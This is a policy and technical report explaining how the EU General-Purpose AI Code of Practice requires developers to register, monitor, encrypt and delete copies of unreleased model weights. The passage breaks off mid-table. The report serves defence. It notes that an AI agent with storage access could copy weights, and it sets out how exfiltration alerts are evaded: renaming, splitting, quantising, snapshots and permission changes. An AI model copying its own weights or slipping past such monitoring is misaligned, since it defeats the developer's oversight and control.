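# Technical controls for unreleased model weights under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

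## What the Code requires for unreleased weights

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the European Union's AI Act. General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

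The Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" below) applies to the fewest companies, because it covers only providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy, includes a statement by the chairs of the drafting groups that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 such providers. Two parts of the Code's security appendix deal with weights that a Signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) has not published. Appendix 4.2 covers storing, moving and running them, and Appendix 4.3 covers the interfaces through which people and software reach them.

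### The file, and why nobody can call it back

Weights, which the Code mostly calls "model parameters", are the numbers a model learns in training. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights in layer after layer of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. The software is comparatively short, and much of it resembles code that anyone can download. Most of the money spent on training goes toward producing the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model without its developer.

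Protection for unreleased weights has to work before a theft, because the developer cannot control a stolen copy. On its own servers, a developer can log requests, block some of them, close a customer's account or switch the model off. A thief can duplicate the stolen file, keep it offline, and train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer also cannot verify that a thief has deleted anything. Under the Code, a Signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable may have to withdraw or recall it, but a recall affects only the provider's own distribution, not stolen copies. The steps left after a theft are mostly paperwork, including an initial report to the authorities within five days of the Signatory becoming aware of a serious breach.

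Take as a running example a model with one trillion parameters, each stored at 16 bits, or 2 bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 TB

Weights of this size fit on a single consumer solid-state drive that can be carried in a pocket. They are also large enough that sending them over a network takes time and shows up in traffic records. Several of the Code's controls depend on one or the other of these facts.

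### From Article 55 to Appendix 4

The legal obligation comes from Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). The clause does not list controls or mention weights.

Weights are introduced in a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law that guides its interpretation but creates no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and model theft among the dangers to consider, and includes securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as a way to address them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the provider's duty is the same whether it offers the model by itself or builds it into a product.

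Commitment 6 of the Code adopts and extends the Act's wording. Signatories commit to adequate protection throughout the model lifecycle, so that the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft remain acceptable. Under Measure 6.1, each Signatory sets its own Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security must withstand. Under Measure 6.2, it implements appropriate mitigations to meet that goal, "including" those in Appendix 4.

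The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set that is also the minimum required. The controls listed in Appendix 4 are therefore a minimum, and a Signatory has to add others if its Security Goal names attackers that the listed controls would not stop.

The appendix has five parts. Besides 4.2 and 4.3, it contains general measures (4.1), such as software updates and strong passwords; measures against insiders (4.4), such as background checks on staff; and ways of testing the defences (4.5), such as red-teaming, in which people play the attacker.

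### A voluntary Code under a binding Act

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a systemic-risk model must comply with the Act. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request) is published. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code gives the example of a gap analysis that compares the provider's own measures with those of the Code. Appendix 4 is therefore likely to serve as a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign the Code.

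Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and a regulator that concentrates on whether they keep to the Code. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the legal benefit as a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But Article 55(2) attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

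As of September 2026, the Commission's list of Signatories includes 21 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not show which chapters the other 21 signed, and providers can opt out of chapters, so 21 is a poor estimate of how many companies have committed to Appendix 4. Some of them may have no model above the systemic-risk threshold. Meta is not on the list, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that it had declined to sign.

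Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes most of the relevant providers as Signatories and names "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool. If the talks fail, the AI Office can demand information, order measures to reduce a risk, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

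In its FAQ on the Code, the Commission also acknowledged that Signatories may need time to implement the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6 in particular. It wrote that the AI Office would treat Signatories still working on them as acting in good faith, because the Code had only just been published. The Commission set no end date for this allowance, but its reason for granting it weakens as time passes.

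### What counts as unreleased

Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 apply to "unreleased model parameters", but the glossary does not define "unreleased". The word usually describes a model that the public cannot use yet. If it had that meaning here, a developer could drop the controls on launch day, even though the parameters would be just as secret and valuable as before.

Commitment 6 settles the matter. Signatories keep up the security mitigations for a model until its parameters are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". The Code's recital on interpretation supports the same reading, because in it the Signatories accept that the commitments serve to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The test is whether the public can download the file, and it gives fairly clear answers:

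- A model that customers use through an app or an API has unreleased weights. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers; the weights stay on the servers.)
- Weights that a developer hands to a cloud company or a licensee under contract are unreleased too, because the public still cannot download them.
- A retired model that no customer can reach any more stays under Commitment 6 for as long as a copy sits in an archive.
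- Snapshots from a training run, which engineers call checkpoints, fall under it as well. The lifecycle in the Code includes development before a model comes to market.

Placing a model on the market is legally separate from releasing its weights. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers, even a model that a company uses only in internal processes counts as placed on the market if those processes are essential to a service for others. Most commercial frontier models are on the market with their weights unreleased.

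The glossary also widens what developers must protect, because its definition of "model" generally includes all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safety mitigations. Developers use such versions for testing, and a thief would probably prefer one because it would not need further training to stop it from refusing harmful requests. A developer that publishes one version of a model presumably keeps its duties for the versions it holds back, although the text does not address this case directly.

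Commitment 6 exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

### The ten objectives

Appendix 4.2 covers each state the file passes through. The 2 TB are stored on disks in several copies, moved between sites over networks or on drives, held briefly on the machine that is about to load them, and then kept in the memory of the chips that run the model, which are in a building that people can enter. Appendix 4.3 covers which people and programs can access the weights while they are in use, and how much they can take out.

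The measures involve several technical terms. A managed device is a machine that the organisation enrols, configures and monitors. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component in a computer that stores keys and can withhold them unless the machine started in an approved state. Non-persistent memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Confidential computing means running a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator and operating system cannot read. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware about which code and configuration it is running. A hardened interface is a route to the weights that lets users run or study the model but restricts what they can copy out.

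| Item | Mitigation objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(1) | Accountability over every stored copy, on all devices and at all locations | A secure internal registry of the devices and locations that hold weights |
| 4.2(2) | Prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices | Access management on every device that stores weights, with an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
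| 4.2(3) | Prevent unauthorised access during transport and at rest | Encryption in transport and storage "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security and the keys on a TPM |
| 4.2(4) | Prevent unauthorised access during temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory |
| 4.2(5) | Prevent unauthorised access during use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", in hardware-based TEEs with attestation |
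| 4.2(6) | Prevent unauthorised physical access to the systems that host weights | Entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces for required staff only, and regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices |
| 4.3(1) | Prevent unnecessary interface access | Explicit authorisation of required people and software only, enforced through multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than one proof of identity) and checked at least every six months |
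| 4.3(2) | Reduce the risk of exploited vulnerabilities or data leakage | Thorough review of the software interfaces by a security team, automated review of their code to the highest standard the company uses for other sensitive code, or both |
| 4.3(3) | Reduce the risk of exfiltration (weights leaving without permission) | Hardened interfaces, by methods such as a limit on the rate of output |
| 4.3(4) | Reduce the risk from insiders and compromised accounts | A limit on how many people have access through interfaces that are not hardened |

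Some objectives are more demanding than others. Six call for preventing something: all those in Appendix 4.2 except the registry, and the one on unnecessary access in Appendix 4.3. The other three in Appendix 4.3 only call for reducing a risk. No control prevents theft by every possible attacker, so "prevent" has to be read relative to the attackers in the Signatory's Security Goal. Even so, a control that only slows those attackers down, such as a limit on output, satisfies an objective to reduce risk but is a weak way to meet an objective to prevent something.

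### The objective binds and the measure can change

Each item opens with a mitigation objective, followed by "through (a)" and a concrete control, which is the listed measure. Under Measure 6.2, a Signatory may depart from a listed measure, for instance because of how its organisation or digital infrastructure works. It must then implement an alternative that achieves the same item's objective.

The listed measure stores the keys to the encrypted 2 TB file on a TPM, which normally sits inside an individual computer. A company with thousands of servers may prefer a central key service that runs on dedicated security hardware. The Code allows this if the service prevents unauthorised access to the file in transport and at rest. The company could not rely on excellent data-centre guards instead, because physical access is a separate item with its own objective.

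Before placing a model on the market, a Signatory must also send the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and mitigations. In it, the company describes its Security Goal, all its security mitigations, and how they meet the goal, including how far they align with outside guidance such as the RAND Corporation's report on securing model weights. Wherever the company replaces a listed measure, it must justify how the replacement achieves the objective.

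The public will see little of this reasoning. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their security. CSET criticises the limited disclosure throughout the chapter for reducing public scrutiny. There is a fair case for keeping security measures secret, since a detailed account of why a company stores its keys differently would also help someone planning to steal them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether replacement measures are as good as the ones they replace.

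### "As appropriate", and measures in stages

Two of the ten listed measures, confidential computing and encryption in transport and storage, include the words "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something even more innovative. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models generally accept as best at a given time, and the state of the art goes beyond it. The standard therefore rises as the industry improves. A company that left out confidential computing because the hardware was immature would have to reconsider once its competitors were using it.

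The Code's opening recital is stricter still. In it, the Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. But a further recital makes mitigation proportionate to the risk, and "necessary" implies that a Signatory can leave out a control that would add nothing. A Signatory could argue this for confidential computing if other controls already keep every attacker in the Security Goal away from the memory of the running machines. The argument looks much harder to make for encryption, because the same sentence also contains "always" and introduces 256-bit security and the TPM with "including", which marks them as a minimum.

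If a Signatory decides that confidential computing is not appropriate for its model, it is unclear whether it has applied the listed measure as written or departed from it and so must justify the departure. The practical difference may be small, because the objective of preventing unauthorised access during use still applies and the Model Report must describe how the mitigations meet the Security Goal either way.

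Measure 6.2 also lets Signatories introduce the required mitigations in stages as a model's capabilities increase. They cannot delay mitigations because of a tight budget or late hardware. The stages do not depend on file size either. In the example, a checkpoint from the first day of training has the same trillion parameters as the finished model and takes up the same 2 TB, but it can do almost nothing and hardly needs the same protection. The stronger controls have to be in place by the point in training when the weights become worth stealing. A Signatory cannot wait for a test to show that this point has been reached, because the Security Goal must take account of expected capabilities as well as current ones. Its Safety and Security Framework, the company-wide document that the AI Office also receives, must describe in advance, at a high level, which security mitigations each risk tier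 would require.

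## Recording every copy and keeping copies off unmanaged devices

The first two objectives in Appendix 4.2 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) require a Signatory to account for every stored copy of the weights and keep unauthorised copies off unmanaged devices. The remaining controls depend on both, because a company can only encrypt, guard or delete the copies it knows about.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats extra, less secure copies as a separate route of attack. A research team may keep a backup that the security team doesn't know about, and forgotten training checkpoints may remain on a server. Its examples come from outside AI. A thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data on 17.5 million people, and attackers reached Uber's user data through database backups in a less secure environment. Better protection of the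 main database would not have helped in either case.

### How one model becomes hundreds of copies

During training, software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals so that a hardware failure wipes out hours of work instead of weeks. Researchers keep many of these checkpoints to study how the model developed or to restart from an earlier point. After training, engineers produce fine-tuned versions (trained further for a particular purpose) and quantised versions, which store each parameter in fewer bits so that the model runs on less hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, the example model shrinks from 2 TB to 0.5 TB. RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently, so a thief could get much of the model's value from the smaller file.

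Once the model is in use, copies go to backup sites and to the serving machines that answer requests. Many of these belong to cloud companies. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement from OpenAI that it did not distribute unreleased weights outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft. Even under that restriction, the registry has to cover computers belonging to two companies.

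Suppose the company in the running example keeps the finished model and 100 checkpoints in its main storage and copies all 101 to each of two backup sites. It runs the model on 500 serving machines, each of which loads the complete weights. Each checkpoint takes up 2 TB, assuming it contains only weights. A checkpoint for resuming training also contains the state of the training algorithm and can be several times larger. The count leaves out fine-tuned and quantised versions, and the duplicates that storage systems make internally in case a disk fails. A disk cache is a copy on a serving machine's own drive, from which the machine can reload the model after a restart.

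| Stored copies | With disk caches | Without disk caches |
|---|---|---|
| Main storage | 101 | 101 |
| Two backup sites | 202 | 202 |
| 500 serving machines | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 803 | 303 |
| Total volume | 1,606 TB | 606 TB |
| Of these, copies of the finished model | 503 | 3 |

Without caches, only three stored copies of the finished model remain. The 500 machines still hold the weights in memory while they run, but they don't store them. The other 300 stored copies are of checkpoints, most of which the company may not need. If it kept 10 checkpoints instead of 100, the total would fall from 303 to 33.

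The caches save time in an emergency. If all 500 machines restart at once without them, main storage has to send out 1,000 TB, which takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes at a combined rate of 125 GB per second. With a local drive that reads 10 GB per second, each machine could reload in 200 seconds. The Code permits both designs, provided the caches are encrypted, but caching adds 500 copies to register, protect and eventually erase.

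### The registry, field by field

Objective 1 is slightly broader than its listed measure. The measure calls for a registry of devices and locations, while the objective is accountability over all copies. A list of servers would not show whether a server holds one version or forty, so the registry needs an entry for each copy. The Code prescribes no format. An entry for one backup might contain the following:

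| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | One hash of the weights and one of the encrypted file | Identifies the contents under any file name |
| Version | Checkpoint 87, 16-bit, with a link to the training run | Shows how capable the copy is and where it came from |
| Location | Backup site B, storage system 4; for rented storage, also the cloud account and region | Lets staff find and inspect the copy |
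| Owner | A named employee and a deputy | Makes someone responsible for keeping or deleting it |
| Key identifier | Key 5521 (the identifier, never the key itself) | Links the copy to the key that decrypts it |
| Creation | Date, reason and approver | Separates authorised copies from others |
| Deletion | Date due, date completed and evidence | Shows when the copy stopped existing |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a different one. Large models usually consist of many files, so the company would hash each file and then hash the list of hashes. It would also need to hash the encrypted files, because encryption changes their contents and a scanner should be able to recognise an encrypted copy without having the key.

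It is better for the storage service to record each copy as part of the copying operation, because employees who must fill in a form afterwards will sometimes forget. The key service can also withhold keys from any device that has no recorded copy. Someone who copies the encrypted file without using the storage service then cannot read it unless they also obtain the original's key.

The registry needs strong protection because it shows where every copy is stored. An intruder who could edit it might also make an illicit copy look authorised. RAND's second security level includes a log of all sensitive interactions, kept in a system that accepts new records but no edits, and changes to the registry belong in such a log.

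A good registry also helps after a theft. The Signatory's initial report to the authorities must cover, to the best of its knowledge, the dates, the chain of events and the model involved. If the stolen file turns up online unaltered, investigators can identify the version from its hash. They need the access logs to work out which copy the thief took, because all copies of a version have the same hash.

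### Comparing the registry with the disks

The registry contains only what someone recorded, so the company has to check it against its actual storage. Scanning software searches file servers, cloud accounts, backup catalogues, serving machines and staff laptops for large files and compares their hashes with those in the registry.

If the scan finds known weights without an entry, the security team has to find out who made the copy and then register or delete it. If an entry has no matching file, someone may have deleted the copy without recording the deletion, or the scan may not have reached it. The most urgent possibility is that the drive is missing.

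Exact hashes find only exact copies, so the scanner should also look for very large files, file formats used for models, and blocks of numbers that match samples from known versions. The format and content checks do not work on a file that someone has encrypted with their own key, and its unexplained size may be the only clue. Scans cannot reach drives stored on a shelf, so staff have to count them by hand and check their serial numbers.

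RAND's second level allows either software that prevents non-compliant copies from being created or regular searches of the network for them. The Code sets no interval for scans, though the interval determines how long an unregistered copy can go unnoticed. Reading all 606 TB in the example at 10 GB per second would take about 17 hours, so a company could compare file listings every day and recalculate every hash less often.

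### The Code does not limit the number of copies

Objective 1 requires Signatories to account for every copy of the weights, but the final text does not limit the number of copies. The only quantities that Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 ask Signatories to limit are the rate of output and the number of people with non-hardened access to the weights, and they give no figure for the number of people.

The drafting history would not change this reading. The main document of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) does not settle whether that draft capped copies, because it contains the commitments and leaves the detailed measures to separate documents. If an earlier version had a cap, the drafters removed it, which would count against reading one into the final text. The main document does show that the drafters wanted to avoid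 "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". A maximum number of copies would be a crude proxy for risk, because one copy on a stolen laptop is more dangerous than fifty in secure data centres.

The idea of a limit may come from RAND, which recommends centralising weights. At RAND's second security level, all copies are on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls, which RAND describes as a prerequisite for many other forms of security. The third level further restricts weights to a small number of centrally managed locations, for instance one each for training, research and production. Several people, including a key executive, must approve every intentional copy of the full weights, and the approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance.

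Each additional location gives an attacker another chance, and good protection at nine sites does not make up for poor protection at the tenth. With fewer locations, a small security team can also know each one well and spot unusual transfers more easily. Weights are easier to confine to a few locations than most secrets are. A later RAND report points out that companies can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas insights about algorithms are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

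A fixed cap on copies would still cause problems. A developer that serves customers on several continents needs copies near them to keep response times short, and needs more machines as demand grows. It also needs backups in separate places, because a fire or a faulty deletion command could destroy a model that was expensive to train. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It would also be unclear what counts as one copy when a storage system spreads a file over hundreds of disks and keeps several duplicates of each piece.

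RAND does not recommend a cap on the total number of copies either. Its fourth level allows several protected environments, each with a copy. At the fifth and strictest level, RAND expects production to need many specialised devices that each hold the weights, and it leaves open whether and how to allow copying between them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes strictly isolated facilities, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and acknowledges that these constraints limit how widely the facilities can be used.

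RAND's advice therefore concerns who may create a copy and where, which is compatible with the Code. A Signatory can meet objective 1 with hundreds of copies if it controls how they are made. It still has good reason to keep few, because every copy adds work under the other objectives. If its Security Goal includes attackers who would search for a weakly protected copy, it will probably need to centralise its storage, though the Code does not explicitly require this.

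### How copy alerts work

The Code does not define "unmanaged device", but the term usually covers an employee's own laptop, a USB drive from a shop, a personal cloud account and any server the company has not enrolled. Enrolment normally installs a digital certificate on the machine, along with software that enforces settings and reports activity. The storage service can then check the certificate before it sends any data.

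Cloud partners are a harder case because they configure much of the hardware. A Signatory could treat a partner's machines as managed if the contract and technical controls let it decide which machines receive weights and see what happens to them. Otherwise, the machines probably would not qualify.

Alerts can draw on several sources. The storage service records which account read which file, from which device, and how much data it sent. Software on each device can detect writes to a USB drive or uploads through a browser. Network sensors can detect large transfers to unfamiliar addresses. The alerting system raises an alert if the destination is not in the company's device inventory or if no approved request covers the copy.

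These lists have to be current. If newly installed machines appear in the inventory a day late, each routine deployment of the model to 500 serving machines sets off false alarms that staff soon learn to ignore. The rules also have to cover accounts that software uses, as well as those of employees. The Code's glossary includes AI models among insider threats, and an AI agent with access to storage could copy a file as easily as an engineer.

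Objective 2 calls for prevention, and an alert that only sends a message may come too late. At 10 gigabits per second, the example's 2 TB takes about 27 minutes to copy and the 4-bit version takes less than 7, so both transfers would be finished by the time an analyst looked at the alert half an hour later. The system should block transfers to unmanaged devices by default and cut off any that begin anyway, so that analysts investigate an attempt rather than a completed copy. Limits on how much data can leave the network, which Appendix 4.3 covers, give the company more time to respond.

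RAND's recommendations would remove many opportunities for such copying. At its second security level, RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. At the third, it recommends disabling USB ports for devices without approval and ending direct read access to the weights, even for authorised users, because such access makes copying trivial.

### Copies that alerts miss

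Renaming a file defeats rules that look for names, but not rules that compare hashes. Compressing, quantising or re-encrypting the file changes its hash, which defeats those rules too. Splitting it defeats rules based on size. If only transfers above 50 GB raise an alert, a thief can send 2 TB of weights in 50 pieces of 40 GB. The remedy is to total the data that leaves under each account over days or weeks, and also across accounts. RAND recommends this kind of aggregation for spotting suspicious queries to a model, and it works equally well for file transfers.

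Engineers often save the result of fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of adjustments to the original weights. They can also merge the adapter into the original, which produces a new 2 TB file. The merged file keeps most of the original model's capabilities but has a different hash, so neither the scanner nor the alert system will recognise it by hash unless the fine-tuning software registers it automatically.

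Snapshots are easy to overlook as copies of the weights because nobody copies a file in the usual sense. A snapshot preserves a whole disk at one moment, so if a serving machine caches the weights on that disk, the snapshot contains them. An administrator who takes a snapshot before a software update may not realise this. In a cloud service, the administrator can then share the snapshot with another account by changing one setting.

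Other leaks involve no copying inside the company. RAND describes how Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data in 2023, including backups of employees' workstations, because an access token gave more permissions than intended. An alert on copying between company devices would not have fired, because the data stayed where it was and only who could access it changed. Companies therefore also need alerts on permission changes for every registered location.

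A decoy can catch what the other rules miss. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use and raising an alert if anyone opens it, but adds that many experts consider such traps ineffective. Decoys are cheap, but an intruder who knows where the real weights are will not open one.

### When a copy is really gone

The duties under Commitment 6 last until unpublished weights are "securely deleted", a phrase the Code does not define. An ordinary delete command is unlikely to be enough, because it usually removes only the file's listing and leaves the data on the disk until something overwrites it. In the example, deleting a checkpoint from main storage also leaves a copy at each of the two backup sites, and perhaps others in old snapshots.

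To erase a copy, a company can overwrite the drive, physically destroy it or destroy the encryption key. Destroying the key is fast and works on copies that are hard to reach, but only if every copy of the key is destroyed, including backups, and no unencrypted version of the file exists. Each version also needs its own key, because destroying a shared key would make files the company wants to keep unreadable. This is another reason to include a key identifier in the registry.

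Unverified deletion has caused leaks before. RAND notes multiple cases in which companies disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. All 2 TB could leave the building on a failed drive from one of the 500 serving machines, since technicians routinely send faulty parts back to manufacturers. If the drive were strongly encrypted and the key stored elsewhere, whoever received it could not read the data. Without that protection, the drive should be destroyed before it leaves the building.

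The deletion field should stay open until someone other than the requester has confirmed that the copy was deleted. The company should then keep the entry, because an investigator may later need to know where the copy used to be.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer could be an internal auditor, an outside security firm or the AI Office, which can ask a Signatory for evidence that it follows the Code. Policies and screenshots prove little here. Records and practical tests are more useful:

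- **The registry and the latest scan results.** The reviewer should see how many files had no entry, how many entries had no file, and how long staff took to resolve each mismatch.
- **Samples in both directions.** The reviewer picks entries at random and asks staff to locate the copies, then picks storage devices at random and checks that every copy on them has an entry.
- **A list of what the scans cover.** It should include cloud accounts, snapshots, drives in storage and partners' machines, and name any locations left out.
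- **A test with a dummy file.** Staff place a harmless file of similar size and format on an unregistered server and measure how long the scan takes to find it. They then try to copy it to an unmanaged laptop, first whole and then renamed, in pieces and as part of a snapshot.
- **The alert history.** It should show what happened after each alert, how quickly someone responded, and how much data had left by then.
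- **Approvals for new copies.** Each record should name the approvers, the reason, the number of copies and the date on which they expire.
- **Proof of deletion for a retired version.** The reviewer asks for the log showing the destruction of the key or the serial numbers of destroyed drives, and then has staff try to restore the version from each backup site.

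## Encrypting stored and moving weights and protecting the keys

Encryption reduces the problem of keeping 2 TB of weights secret to keeping a 32-byte key secret. Objective 3 of Appendix 4.2 in the *Code of Practice* therefore covers the keys as well as the stored and moving weights. Objective 4 covers the weights while they are in use, when a machine has to decrypt them and hold them as plaintext (unencrypted data).

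### Envelope encryption

Large storage systems commonly use two layers of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts ("wraps") the data key. A key service holds the master key and never gives it out. For one checkpoint in the running example, the process looks like this:

1. The storage service requests a new data key. The key service generates 256 random bits and returns them in two forms, plain and wrapped.
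2. The storage service encrypts the 2 TB with the plain data key, saves the wrapped key next to the file, and erases the plain one from its memory.
3. Later, another machine needs the checkpoint. It fetches the encrypted file and sends the wrapped key to the key service, along with proof of its own identity.
4. The key service checks the request against a policy. The policy might let research machines open checkpoints and let serving machines open only the finished model. It can also require evidence of the software a machine is running.
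5. If the request passes, the key service unwraps the data key and sends it over an encrypted connection. It logs the request either way.
6. The machine decrypts the file into memory and erases the data key.

The key service handles only a 32-byte key at a time, never the 2 TB weights file, so one service can supply a whole fleet of servers. Storage staff can move and back up the file but cannot read it, as long as other people control the key access policy.

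The draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises designing systems so that the loss of one key exposes as little data as possible. If each version has its own data key, a thief who obtains one key can open that version but not the other 100. The master key opens all of them, so it needs much stronger protection.

Whole-disk encryption is simpler but protects less. The server unlocks the drive at startup, and from then on any program with permission to read the weight file gets plaintext. The encryption therefore protects the weights from someone who steals the drive but not from an intruder on the running server.

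### Splitting 2 TB into pieces

The cipher AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) is a common choice for large files. Dworkin (2007) specified GCM for NIST in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. GCM encrypts the data and calculates a tag, a short value that reveals whether anyone has altered the data.

One GCM operation can encrypt at most 2^39 − 256 bits, a limit that *cipher*, a proposed code change to enforce it in software, cites from the standard. The limit exists because GCM works on blocks of 16 bytes and numbers them with a 32-bit counter, which leaves 2^32 − 2 blocks for data:

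(2^32 − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or about 64 GiB

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 68,719,476,704 ≈ 29.1

The example file must therefore be encrypted in at least 30 separate pieces. If software let the counter wrap around, GCM would encrypt two stretches of the file with the same masking sequence. Anyone who combined the two encrypted stretches could cancel out the mask and learn how the underlying weights differ.

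Engineers have good reason to use much smaller pieces, because a machine can't check a piece's tag until it has processed the whole piece. With 64 GiB pieces, it would have to hold 64 GiB of unverified data. Splitting the file into 64 MiB pieces produces 29,803 of them, and the extra values stored with each piece add less than 1 MB in total. Smaller pieces also let several processor cores work in parallel. The tag should cover each piece's position and version, so that nobody can reorder the pieces or slip in one from an older checkpoint.

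Each operation also needs an initialisation vector (IV), a number that must not repeat under the same key. NIST's *Proposal to Revise SP 800-38D* stresses that GCM's security depends strongly on IVs not repeating. A repeated IV reuses the mask and can also let an attacker forge tags. Numbering the pieces from 1 to 29,803 under a fresh data key avoids repeats. If a job crashes halfway and restarts with the same key and numbers but slightly different weights, it reuses IVs on different data, so a restarted job should request a new key.

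A lower limit sometimes applies to the total data encrypted under one key. In the GitHub discussion *AEAD encryption limitations*, a user quotes a limit of 350 GB for AES-GCM from the documentation of the cryptography library libsodium and asks where it comes from. It plausibly comes from a standard formula for how well an attacker can tell the encrypted file from random data. AES never produces the same output block for two different inputs under one key, whereas random data would occasionally contain repeats, so an attacker can look for the missing repeats. Their advantage is at most about n² ÷ 2^129 for n blocks, or roughly 2^-60 for 350 GB and 2^-55 for 2 TB. Both are negligible, and the attack would not reveal the weights. A cautious company can still stay below 350 GB per key by using six data keys for a 2 TB file.

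The GCM standard is under revision. NIST asked in early 2025 whether it should specify variants suited to today's highest-throughput uses, and took further comments until 31 July (NIST, 2026). It makes sense to record the algorithm with every encrypted file, so that the company can switch algorithms later and still know which files use the old one.

### Changing keys, and what encryption costs in speed

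Changing the master key is quick because the weights don't have to be re-encrypted. The key service unwraps the 101 data keys, about 3 KB of key material, and wraps them again under the new master key. The company must also replace the wrapped keys at both backup sites before it destroys the old master key, or those backups become unreadable.

Replacing the master key does not help if a data key has leaked, because the leaked key still opens the file. The company then has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key, which takes 10 minutes at 10 GB per second for the three stored copies of one version. A thief who copied the encrypted file before the change can still open that copy with the leaked key.

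NIST's draft includes a suspended state for keys, which gives an organisation time to investigate a possible compromise. If the key service refuses all requests during that time, no further machine can load the model. The 500 serving machines can keep running with the weights already in memory, but any that restart can't reload them and will stop serving. The company should decide in advance how long it could accept losing machines this way.

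Encryption usually slows loading only slightly. AES-256 needs about 40 percent more computation than AES-128, because it processes each block in 14 rounds instead of 10, but server processors have built-in instructions for it. At 3 GB per second, a cautious figure for recent hardware, one core decrypts the 2 TB in about 11 minutes, and 16 cores do it in 42 seconds. Four cores can keep up with a local drive that delivers 10 GB per second. If all 500 machines load from main storage at once, each receives only 0.25 GB per second, and a single decrypting core is idle most of the time.

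Processor benchmarks leave out storage, the network and the transfer to the chips that run the model. Before claiming that encryption is too slow or adds no delay, a company should compare how long the same model takes to load on a production machine with and without encryption.

### What "256-bit security" means

The Code requires encryption "with at least 256-bit security" but does not define the phrase. In cryptography, a method has a strength of s bits if breaking it takes about 2^s operations. NIST rates AES-256 at 256 bits, so it meets the requirement for stored files as long as the key is generated and protected at the same strength. NIST gives the example of a 256-bit key wrapped with AES-128. The file is still encrypted with AES-256, but its protection drops to 128 bits. The master key that encrypts the file's key must therefore also be an AES-256 key, and the random number generator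 that produces both keys must support 256-bit strength.

Moving weights are harder to protect to this standard. Two machines that share no key have to agree on one over the network, which they do by exchanging public values from which an eavesdropper cannot work out the secret. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, starts with such a key exchange and then switches to a cipher such as AES. The exchange is often the weaker part, as NIST's ratings show:

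| Way of agreeing on a key | Strength | Designed to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
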